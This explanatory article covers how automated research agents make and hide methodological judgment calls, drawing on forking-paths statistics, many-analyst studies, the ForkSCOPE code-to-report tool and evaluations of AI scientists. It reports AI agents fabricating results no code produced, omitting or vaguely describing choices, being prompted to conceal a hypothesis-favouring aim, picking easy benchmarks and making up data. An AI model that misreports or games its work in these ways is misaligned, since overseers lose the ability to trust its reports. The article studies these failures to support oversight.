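# How automated research agents should disclose their methodological judgment calls to overseers

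## What a hidden judgment call is, with a worked example

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs an analysis or experiment with software tools and then writes up the result. Most run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to programs that let it open files and write and run code. For example, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each of their agents a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The agents had a Python session, a command line, a file editor and at most an hour. Each agent decided for itself how to clean the data, what to do about missing values, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, then submitted its code and a written report.

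The overseer is the person or team who decides whether to rely on that report. This might be a safety team that wants to know whether a new model deceives users more often than the old one, or a health agency that wants to know whether a drug's side effects differ by age. Overseers can often also get the trace, which is the full record of the run, including its code, commands, intermediate results and any visible reasoning. But a trace can run to hundreds of messages, and an overseer with many results to review will mostly read the reports.

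A study contains many forks, which are points where the agent must choose among several defensible options. The choice is a judgment call if neither the task nor accepted method dictates it. A choice that is present in the agent's code but not stated in its report is a silent decision, and a hidden judgment call is a judgment call that is also a silent decision. Most hidden judgment calls are harmless, because nobody needs to know, for example, which of two equivalent software libraries computed an average. The ones that matter are material choices, where a defensible alternative would change the conclusion or its stated certainty.

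Judgment calls arise even in the most routine parts of a study. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) examined how roughly 30 articles in one journal handled reaction times that seemed too short or too long to be genuine. Some articles excluded the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others excluded everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Cutoffs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. The difficulty is that none of these rules is necessarily wrong. An agent analyzing the same data also has to choose a cutoff, and it does so in one line of code.

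### Judgment calls, errors and misconduct

Suppose an agent drops every response under 200 milliseconds. If the task left the cutoff open, that is a judgment call, and a colleague who would have used 150 can disagree without thinking the work incompetent. If the response times were in seconds but the agent read them as milliseconds, and so threw out nearly all the data, that is an error that nobody would defend once they saw it, and it can only be fixed. If the agent tried five cutoffs, found that only 200 gave the answer it wanted, and wrote the report as though it had planned to use 200 from the start, that would be misconduct in a human researcher. This behaviour is generally called selective reporting, which means running several analyses and reporting those that look best without saying so.

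An overseer does not have to settle the hard question of whether an AI system can intend to deceive. Selective reporting is visible in the trace regardless of what went on inside the model, as when the log contains five runs and the report mentions one. Fabrication, which latitude about method cannot excuse, is also visible there. In their pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues caught agents writing confident reports around results that no code had produced.

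Errors, fabrications and judgment calls need different responses. An overseer can have an error corrected, and can refuse to use an agent that fabricates. A judgment call has nothing to correct, but the overseer needs to know that the agent made it and how much the results depend on it. The overseer can learn this only if the agent discloses it.

Honesty alone does not prevent hidden judgment calls. *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry from FORRT, a group that promotes training in open research, distinguishes intentional practices from unintentional ones that can have the same effect on results. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) warned that a focus on misdeeds does damage in two ways. Critics who point out a statistical flaw seem to be accusing someone of cheating, and researchers who know they are not cheating conclude that their work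 is fine. People who build agents can also make the mistake of focusing only on honesty. An agent trained never to fabricate results or hide a failed run can still deliver a result that depends on a choice nobody knows about.

### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that an honest, single analysis can mislead. The argument depends on the definition of a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. If there is no effect and the researcher runs one test fixed in advance, there is a 5% chance of getting a significant result, which is called a false positive.

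Here *y* stands for the data, *T* for the test and φ for all the settings of the analysis (exclusions, coding rules, control variables and which groups to compare). Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures.

- **A single classical test**, *T*(*y*). There is only one test to run.
- **A pre-chosen test**, *T*(*y*; φ). Many settings are possible, but the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
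- **A data-dependent test**, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- **Fishing**, *T*(*y*; φ_j) for *j* = 1 to *J*. The researcher runs *J* tests and reports the best.

Researchers who hear that their p-value is unreliable often reply that they ran only one test. That is a fair defence against the charge of fishing, but it doesn't show that they fixed their analysis choices, φ, before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken think most of them ran a test that depended on the data.

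A researcher has data on men and women, and there is no effect in either group. She looks at the averages, sees a bigger gap among the men, thinks of a sensible reason why men should respond more, and tests only the men. She has run one test, but she would have tested the women if their gap had been bigger, so she gets a false positive whenever either group would have given one. With two independent groups, that happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, almost double the nominal 5%. A p-value describes what would happen over repeated datasets, so it depends on what she would have done with other datasets.

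Real studies offer far more than two options. Gelman and Loken imagine an experiment on whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. The pattern might appear only among men (perhaps because men are more ideological), only among women (perhaps because women are more sensitive to context), or only in the health-care version (perhaps because health care is currently the more contentious issue). Party identification is measured on a seven-point scale, so researchers must also decide which scores count as Democrat and what to do with independents. They could explain every outcome, and each explanation would feel like the obvious reading of the theory.

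Two 2013 papers in the same psychology journal compared women at high fertility with women at other times of the menstrual cycle. The first used days 6 to 14 as the high-fertility window and all other days as the comparison, while the second used days 7 to 14 and days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. The first reported an overall effect, and the second reported an effect that ran in opposite directions for single and married women. Both results were statistically significant, and either team could truthfully say that it had followed the literature in choosing its days.

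Gelman and Loken defend criticising people for analyses they never ran. They accept that this sounds odd, but argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has already made a claim about hypothetical data. Nobody can check what human authors would have done with different data, but an overseer can rerun an agent on shuffled data, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, and see which analysis it picks.

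The argument applies mainly when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that when a real difference is large and the data are good, most ways of analyzing the data lead to the same conclusion.

### How fast false positives add up

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tests comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^*k*. For 16 tests, that is 56%. Four methodological choices with two options each are enough to produce 16 possible analyses.

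Those sixteen paths would not be independent, though, because they all use the same data. If chance has made one group look worse on one measure, it will probably look worse on a related measure too, so false positives cluster in some datasets and are absent from others. If all sixteen tests always agreed, they would amount to a single test, and the false positive rate would stay at 5%. The rate for correlated analyses lies between 5% and the rate for independent tests, and researchers usually find it by simulation.

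Simmons and colleagues coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices open to someone collecting and analysing data. They generated 15,000 random samples containing no effect and counted how often a researcher who used common freedoms would find a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. The baseline was a comparison of two groups of 20.

| Freedom used | False-positive rate |
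|---|---|
| Two correlated outcome measures, tested separately and averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The two outcome measures give three tests. Because the tests are correlated, their false positive rate was about a third lower than the 14.3% that three independent tests would have produced. The combined rate in the last row is still roughly what 18 independent tests would give, because every outcome can be combined with every subset and every adjustment. Checking the results as they come in raises the false positive rate even without the other choices. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional one, and stops either at significance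 or at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then gave their birth date and their father's age. With an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the control group (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth. The write-up reported true numbers but left out the choices that produced them.

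Their remedy was disclosure. Researchers who drop observations should also report the result with those observations included, and those who adjust for a variable should also report the unadjusted result. Researchers still choose their methods, and readers can see what depends on those choices. The remedy relies on most researchers trying to be honest, and Simmons and colleagues admit that it will not stop one who is set on deceiving.

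### What happens when many analysts take the same data

Simulations show how flexible choices could affect results. Many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts investigate the same question using the same data, show how far competent people's results diverge in practice.

In the best-known of these studies, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Together they used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' expertise,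 their prior beliefs and the quality ratings they gave one another explained little of the spread.

Some of that spread may come from teams answering different questions. The raw gap in red cards is a different quantity from the gap between players in the same position. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for their agents because analysts with different estimands can seem to disagree when both are right. An unstated choice of estimand is still a hidden judgment call, and possibly the most consequential kind.

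In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and tried to catalogue every decision the teams made. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12. The 107 decisions common enough to analyse and the researchers' traits together explained less than 5% of the variance in the numerical estimates. Breznau and colleagues concluded that analysts make choices "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". If they are right, a human or AI analyst asked to list its judgment calls will leave out the ones it never noticed.

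How alarming the immigration study is depends on how the variation is measured. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reports that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. The teams mostly agreed that the effect was tiny but differed over whether it was significant, which is easy to do with a dataset of tens of thousands of people. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore be ordinary statistical noise rather than undiscovered decisions. *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) agrees that the variation looks smaller when measured by effect size. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) adds that the teams had several hypotheses to consider, with at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support. For an overseer,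 this means that a yes-or-no verdict near a threshold is much more fragile than the estimate behind it.

A later dispute over the same data shows how hard it can be to tell a judgment call from an error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams favouring immigration found more positive effects than teams opposing it, and that five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reran the analysis and argued that the result depends on a coding error that in effect removed 80 data points from four teams. They also found that the result disappears under the outcome definition and weighting that Breznau had used in the earlier paper. On their account, the finding rests partly on a mistake and partly on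 defensible choices. Borjas and Breznau have published a response, and it is too early to consider the dispute settled.

Each of these studies examined one question, perhaps a contentious one, so they may show the worst case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took 100 published studies from across those fields and had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each, for 504 reanalyses in all. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions held up better, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the original one, 24% finding no effect or proving inconclusive, and 2% finding an effect in the opposite direction. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion.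 Experiments held up better than observational studies, perhaps because they involve fewer analytical choices. These results may slightly overstate how robust the literature is, because the analysts had seen the original papers, which may have pulled them towards agreement, and the sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose results nobody could reproduce.

### A worked example: two models and an imperfect judge

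In this invented example, a safety team asks a research agent whether a new model, A, misbehaves more often than its predecessor, B. The agent gives both models the same 200 prompts and has a third AI system, the judge, flag the answers that count as misbehaviour. The judge flags 60 of A's answers (30%) and 40 of B's (20%). The agent has also checked four other behaviours on the same prompts. It now has to decide what to conclude from the counts.

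**Whether to correct for the judge's mistakes.** People have hand-labelled a sample of answers, and by that standard the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 (it flags 80% of the answers that really are misbehaviour) and a specificity of 0.9 (it passes 90% of the answers that are fine, and so wrongly flags 10% of them). Flagged answers are therefore a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

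Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 28.6%, and for B it is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 14.3%. A's raw rate is one and a half times B's, and its corrected rate is twice B's. Reporting either rate is defensible. The raw rate needs no assumptions about the judge, but it measures flags rather than misbehaviour. The corrected rate measures misbehaviour, provided that the judge errs equally often on both models. If A's writing style sets off false alarms, and the judge's specificity on A is actually 0.8, then A's true rate is 0.10 / 0.60 = 16.7%, and most of the gap between A and B disappears.

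**Which test to run.** An unpaired test treats the 200 answers from A and the 200 from B as two separate samples. The gap of 10 percentage points is then about 2.3 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate), and p is about 0.02. A paired test uses the fact that both models received the same prompts. Say the judge flagged both models on 30 prompts and neither on 130. Those 160 prompts provide no evidence about which model misbehaves more. The other 40 are discordant, meaning the judge flagged only one model, which was A on 30 of them and B on 10. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, each discordant prompt would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would be about 0.002. Most statisticians would prefer the paired test here because the unpaired one wastes information. Agents and people do run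 the unpaired test, though, and in this case it gives the more cautious result.

The agent has to decide how strict its significance threshold should be, because it tested five behaviours and each test adds a chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01. An agent that regards the five behaviours as one investigation will apply the correction, but one that thinks the team asked only about this behaviour can reasonably keep 0.05.

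| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test, p ≈ 0.02 | A is worse | No significant difference |
| Paired test, p ≈ 0.002 | A is worse | A is worse |

The choice of test doesn't change the verdict if the agent keeps the 0.05 threshold, but it does if the agent corrects for testing five behaviours. Correcting for the judge's errors, assuming the error rates are known and equal, changes the size of the headline effect but not the p-values.

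Suppose the agent applies the stricter threshold, runs the unpaired test first and gets p = 0.02, which misses the threshold. It then notices that the prompts are the same for both models, runs the paired test and gets p = 0.002. The agent reports: "Model A misbehaved twice as often as Model B (28.6% vs 14.3%, p = 0.002)." The arithmetic is right, and the paired test was the better choice. But the safety team does not learn that the agent corrected the rates, that the correction assumes the judge is equally fair to both models, or that an earlier test had missed the threshold. The team also can't tell whether the agent would have looked for a second test if the first had given p = 0.004.

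## Listing the choices an agent makes and finding those its report omits

The safety team could have asked about the judge, the test and the threshold, but people rarely think of such alternatives unprompted, so an overseer does better with a list. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people viewed data analyses by an AI agent and seldom suggested specific alternatives that were not already on the screen.

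Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) published a checklist for psychology in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*. It lists 34 researcher degrees of freedom: two in forming the hypothesis, seven in design, four in data collection, 15 in analysis and six in reporting. They based it on studies they had run, replicated, reanalysed or read, and they warn that it may be incomplete. Much of it applies in other fields. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, describe similar freedom in how software researchers process data, define their measures and choose a model. The checklist has no entries for AI judges or training runs, so the inventory below adds some. Examples that begin with "suppose" are invented.

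### Forks in choosing and preparing the data

An agent chooses its data early, and that choice alone can determine its conclusion. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new model is better at programming than the old one. It can use a public benchmark, but the answers may have leaked into the new model's training data, so some of the improvement may be memorization. Or it can use a private benchmark, which has far fewer problems and may be too small to detect a real improvement.

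The choice of comparison group can also have a large effect on the result. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) describes a composite case in which a health plan uses an AI assistant to estimate how much a care programme saves. The comparison group comes from a different insurance product with different rules for processing claims, so its costs might have moved differently even without the programme. The assistant still returns a significant saving with a narrow confidence interval, and a reader can't see the problem in those numbers.

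Exclusions change who or what the result is about. In an experiment, one analyst might drop participants who failed an attention check while another keeps everyone. Dropping them usually just removes noise. But if the treatment makes people inattentive, the treated group loses more participants than the control group, and the groups are no longer comparable.

An agent also has to decide how to handle missing values. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and runs out of time on the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if the agent counts the timeouts as failures, and 75% if the agent drops them as missing. An agent can also use one of several methods to estimate missing values from the rest of the data, which is called imputation.

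Then the agent has to turn raw columns into variables. Wicherts and colleagues note that an experiment with three conditions allows seven analyses: compare all three, compare any of the three pairs, or merge two conditions and compare them with the third. In the football data, an analyst can treat skin tone as a continuous scale or split it into light and dark. Splitting it requires deciding where the middle category goes. If those players get red cards at the same rate as light-skinned players, putting them in the dark group shrinks the difference in red-card rates between the two groups.

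Variables with the same name may also measure different things. In another of Ashton's composite cases, a company checks for pay discrimination after a merger by comparing employees with the same job title and length of service. A "Senior Analyst" at one firm does the work of a manager at the other. One firm counts service from the hiring date and the other from the last change of role. The comparison shows no significant disparity, but it matched people with different jobs.

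### Forks in fitting and testing the model

Covariates are the variables an analysis adjusts for. If defenders get more red cards than forwards, and dark-skinned players are more often defenders, then adjusting for position narrows the gap in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Adjusting can also remove part of the effect under study. A referee who is biased in giving red cards may also be biased in giving yellow cards, so adjusting for yellow cards may hide some of that bias.

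The choice of model includes small technical steps that are easy to overlook. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents a dataset from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, where the estimand was a ratio of geometric means of task times. A geometric mean relies on logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the agents had to decide how to handle zeros. Suppose the recorded times are 0, 10, 10 and 10 minutes. Dropping the zero gives a geometric mean of 10 minutes. Adding one minute to every time and subtracting it afterward gives 5 minutes. Adding a hundredth of a minute instead gives 1.8 minutes. All three fixes are common, and an agent can apply any of them in less than a line of code.

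Standard errors depend on which observations the agent treats as independent. Suppose it samples ten answers to each of 100 questions. That makes 1,000 answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. With *m* answers per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

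If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and the standard error is about 2.3 times as large. An average that seemed to be 3 standard errors above a target (p ≈ 0.003) is then only 1.3 standard errors above it (p ≈ 0.2). Ignoring the grouping would be an error here, but in other datasets the right grouping is debatable. In the football data, for example, each row pairs one player with one referee, so an analyst can group by player, by referee or by both.

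The choice of statistical test includes whether to pair observations, as in the two-model example, and whether to run a one-sided or two-sided test. A two-sided test counts surprising results in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the predicted direction. Bertran and colleagues asked their agents for two-sided p-values, then converted them to one-sided ones for their main results because each hypothesis predicted a direction. This turns a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04 if the effect is in the predicted direction and 0.96 if it is in the opposite direction.

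Correcting for a judge's errors changed the size of the gap in the two-model example. Correcting for multiple comparisons changes which results count as significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6. Four are significant at 0.05 without correction. The Bonferroni correction leaves one. Holm's method, which gives the same protection against even a single false positive but relaxes the threshold after each significant result, leaves two. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, keeps all four. The overseer therefore needs to know which method the agent used, and a report that says only "significant after correction" omits this.

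### Forks in training runs, stopping and the verdict

Agents that run machine-learning experiments also have to choose random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting values. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will beat the average run by about 1.2 points. An agent that compares the best of five runs of its own method with one run of the old method will usually find an improvement even if there is none. Leaving the other four runs out of the report is selective reporting. How many seeds to run, and whether to report the mean or the median, are ordinary judgment calls.

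A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Some researchers evaluate the last checkpoint, and others evaluate the one that did best on a separate validation set. Both practices are defensible, but picking the best checkpoint favors methods whose scores fluctuate more.

Stopping rules matter for analysis as well as for data collection. If an agent looks for bugs after a disappointing result and stops after a welcome one, the remaining bugs will tend to favour the hypothesis, even if every fix was correct. Ashton calls the way AI assistance makes this worse "invisible forking". Trying another specification takes seconds, the assistant keeps no record of earlier attempts unless the analyst creates one, and in a conversation each new attempt feels like a refinement.

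Finally, the agent needs a rule for turning the numbers into a verdict. Suppose a new training method improves accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 2.9. An agent that only needs the interval to exclude zero will report that the method works, while one that wants to be confident of a gain of at least one point will report that the evidence falls short. The verdict also depends on which answers are available. Bertran and colleagues let their agents choose only between "supported" and "not supported", and "not supported" covered both evidence against the hypothesis and evidence too weak to settle it.

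### Recovering the decisions from the code

With this inventory an overseer knows what to ask about, but someone still has to find out what a particular agent did. One way is to check the agent's code against a fixed catalogue. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) searches each agent's files, using the same text patterns, for the 193 yes-or-no variables that Breznau and colleagues listed for their human teams. Of these, 27 are administrative entries or unused country codes. The method takes little effort, is repeatable, and allows direct comparison with the human teams. It needs care, however, because the agents' planning documents also name countries they had decided to exclude, so the search for countries covers only the code that ran.

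A catalogue of choices will miss any choice that its compilers never saw. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decisions by 207 of their agents into 21 prepared categories, a third fitted none of them. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng's own system, released in September 2026, builds its categories from the code instead. Language models make the individual judgments, ordinary programs apply them, and a person decides the doubtful cases.

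ForkSCOPE first has a model divide each script into lines that carry a decision and lines that do not, such as those that load files or draw plots. If the model skips any lines, the program rejects its answer and makes it try again. The model then divides the written report into claims and other text, and links each decision in the code to any claim that describes it. Decisions with no link are the silent ones. Where the code and a claim describe the same step differently, ForkSCOPE records a misalignment.

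Suppose a script loads the football data, drops players who have no skin-tone rating, averages two raters' scores for the rest, and fits a regression with standard errors grouped by player. The report reads: "We analysed players with complete ratings using a regression with standard errors grouped by referee." Loading the file is not a decision. Dropping players is a decision that the report states. Averaging the raters' scores is a silent decision, because the report omits it. The grouping of the standard errors is a misalignment, because the script groups them by player but an overseer who read only the report would believe they were grouped by referee.

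An overseer checking a single report could stop there. To compare many analyses, ForkSCOPE also has to match different descriptions of the same choice, because almost every description it extracts is unique. It merges two descriptions into one option if swapping one step for the other would leave the analysis unchanged. In doubtful cases it keeps them separate, because a wrong merge would make analysts seem to agree when they did not.

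The options must then be grouped into forks. ForkSCOPE has a model judge whether one competent analyst could use both options in one script, because similar wording is a poor guide to which options compete. Dropping players with missing ratings and imputing those ratings are rival options at one fork, because an analyst cannot do both in the same main analysis. An analyst can drop those players and also cluster standard errors by referee, so those options belong to different forks. Running a second option in an extra analysis labeled as a robustness check does not count as using both, since the purpose of such a check is to try the rival option.

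The program also checks these judgments against the scripts. If two supposed rivals appear together in two or more analyses, it separates them. It then repeats the merging and grouping until a round changes at most 2% of the forks or the program reaches a set limit on rounds.

### What the reports left out

Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 223 analyses of the football question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents produced 204 of them in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, and human teams produced the other 19 in the original many-analyst study. That study's archive covers 31 human teams, but only 19 had deposited a script. The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 each, which ForkSCOPE reduced to 777 options at 317 forks.

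Many of the choices ForkSCOPE found would have been hard to list in advance. It recovered at least ten of the eleven decision points in a codebook that Bertran and colleagues prepared for this dataset, but 60% of the most common decision points it found were not in the codebook. Some of those appeared in more than half of the analyses. One of the unlisted choices was to switch off all software warnings, which could hide a sign that a model had failed to fit.

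About 64% of the decisions in the agents' code could be recovered from their written reports, compared with about 53% for the human teams. When a report did mention a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. Balaji and colleagues also report that only 7 to 9% of decisions were silent. This appears to conflict with the 64% recovery rate, which means that 36% of the agents' decisions were missing.

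The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different tests. To count silent decisions, the model reads the code and looks for any claim that refers to each decision. It may link a sentence such as "we adjusted for player characteristics" to a line that adjusts for height, weight and position. The recovery rate seems to measure whether someone with only the prose could work out what the code did, because ForkSCOPE uses it to decide whether it can map analyses that come without code. The same sentence would fail that test because it doesn't name the characteristics.

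If both figures cover the same decisions, then for every decision the agents' reports omitted, there were roughly three or four that they mentioned too vaguely to pin down. Vagueness would then be a bigger problem for overseers than omission. An overseer who checked only whether a report mentions each choice would pass most of these reports, even though a reader could not reconstruct the analysis from them.

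Bertran and colleagues had instructed these agents to document every methodological choice, giving covariates, exclusions, transformations and missing data as examples. The agents' disclosure still fell short, and agents without such an instruction might well disclose less. In one of the five versions of the prompt, however, the researchers also told the agent not to reveal that its aim was to make the data support the hypothesis as strongly as possible.

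The silent rate is also less certain than a range of 7 to 9% suggests. When Balaji and colleagues replaced Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet as the model that linked code to prose, the rate roughly doubled. They have not established which model was more accurate. An overseer who tracks silent decisions over time should therefore use the same linking model throughout, because a change in the rate caused by switching models may be mistaken for a change in how openly the agents report their decisions.

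An overseer most needs to know disclosure recall, the share of an agent's material choices that its report states, and neither figure quite measures this. ForkSCOPE gives a trivial rounding step the same weight as an exclusion that reverses the conclusion. It also works from the final script and report, so it would miss an analysis that the agent ran, deleted and never mentioned.

These results come from one dataset and one AI model, which was released in September 2025, and much stronger models now exist. Bertran and colleagues chose the football study as the dataset whose published findings were most likely to be in the models' training data. Agents that have seen a well-known analysis may copy both its choices and its way of describing them. The comparison with humans is even weaker because it covers only 19 teams, and Balaji and colleagues advise against drawing firm conclusions from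 it.

### Which forks divided the analysts and which moved the verdict

No overseer will want to hear about 317 forks, and most of them came up in only a few analyses. Counting the options at a fork is a poor way to find the important ones, because a fork can have many options that hardly anyone takes. Balaji and colleagues use the effective number of options, which is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

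where each *s* is the share of analyses that took a given option. Take two forks with three options each. If the shares at one are 96%, 2% and 2%, the squares add up to 0.922 and the effective number is 1.1, so in practice there was hardly any choice. If the shares at the other are 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares add up to 0.38 and the effective number is 2.6. Three equally popular options would give exactly 3.

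They call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options is above 1.5. Seventeen forks qualified.

This definition is loose because it counts never reaching a fork as one of the options. If 60% of analyses reach a fork and all do the same thing there, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the effective number is 1.9. Any fork that between 25% and 78% of analyses reach therefore qualifies, even if all of them make the same choice. Of the 18 forks that met the 25% requirement, 17 also passed the test for disagreement. Whether an analyst takes a step at all can be an important difference, but an overseer should read "pivotal" as meaning that the analyses differed, not necessarily that analysts weighed the same options and chose differently.

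The list of common forks is fairly stable. ForkSCOPE can find from about 281 to 317 forks in identical input, but nearly all of that variation is among the rare ones. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the whole map from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same.

Analysts can split evenly over a choice that makes no difference, so a pivotal fork is not necessarily a material one. To see which forks were associated with different verdicts, Balaji and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each agent's verdict from its choices at 36 forks. They then divided the model's fit among the forks using Shapley values. A fork's Shapley value is the average improvement in fit from adding that fork, taken over every order in which the forks could be added. The model accounted for 49% of the variation in verdicts in the data used to fit it and 29% in held-out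 data. The table gives some of the forks' contributions to the 49%.

| Fork | Percentage points of variation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How to estimate the standard errors | 11.5 | < 0.001 |
| Which model, estimator and standard-error method to use together | 4.1 | 0.018 |
| What to do about missing skin-tone ratings | 4.0 | 0.037 |
| Whether to treat skin tone as continuous or split it | 3.7 | 0.13 |
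| What rule decides whether the effect is supported | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| Where to put the middle skin-tone category | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| Which covariates to adjust for | 2.0 | 0.41 |

The choice of standard errors accounts for almost a quarter of what the model explains, nearly three times as much as any other fork. Its real share may be higher, because the next fork in the table partly covers the same choice. Three of the authors checked a sample of forks by hand and found several that also combined separate decisions in this way.

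Standard errors change how certain an estimate looks without changing the estimate, so they matter most when the result is close to the threshold. In held-back data, the same 36 forks predicted only 8% of the variation in effect size, not much better than Breznau and colleagues' catalogue did for human teams. Most of the variation therefore remains unexplained, even after a detailed reading of the code.

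The agents' choices were not randomized, so the table shows association rather than cause. The prompts are an obvious confounder. Bertran and colleagues told agents in two of the five conditions to search for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis and to prefer standard-error methods that helped. Those agents would have been more likely both to choose such methods and to report support for the hypothesis. The regression cannot separate the effect of the method from that of everything else they did to reach that verdict.

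An agent that disclosed only its choices at pivotal forks would also leave out rare choices that matter. Balaji and colleagues cite dropping a sensitive covariate, which only 22 of the 223 analyses did. That is too few for the fork to count as pivotal, but they included it among the 36 because the analyses that dropped the covariate still stood apart from the rest. A reader of one of those 22 reports would have particular reason to want the choice disclosed, since most other analysts would have chosen differently.

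## What evaluations of AI scientists show about selective reporting

ForkSCOPE misses experiments that an agent ran but left out of its report. To find these, evaluators have to compare the report with everything the agent did. Several groups have done this for "AI scientists", research agents that take a project from an idea to a finished paper, usually in machine learning.

### Choosing the data and the measure

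Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) tested two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and running many experiments but reporting the one with the best test score. Both systems are old by now. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

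Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. Each item is a string of colored shapes, and a hidden rule (for example, that the string has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red) determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". The system has to train a model that predicts the label. Because the researchers made all the data, they could change one thing at a time and see whether the system's behavior changed.

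One test of benchmark choice asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets made for the test. The datasets ranged from easy to hard, had random five-letter names and were shuffled before every run. The only clue to difficulty was a made-up "state of the art" score, which was higher for easier datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 was given these scores, 47% of its picks came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% without them. These figures cover only the plans that named benchmarks, which were 350 of 1,000 with scores and 308 of 1,000 without. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. It chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list.

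If a paper names its four benchmarks, readers know which ones the system used, but not that it had 20 candidates or that it took the ones at the top of the list.

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80% or 70%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A much higher score suggests that the system has seen the test labels. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each did 20 runs, and neither trained on test data. One Agent Laboratory run still scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, because it had used only part of the dataset. Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 also exceeded the ceiling, three of them with a score of 100%, and Luo and colleagues found that the system had often subsampled the data or made up its own.

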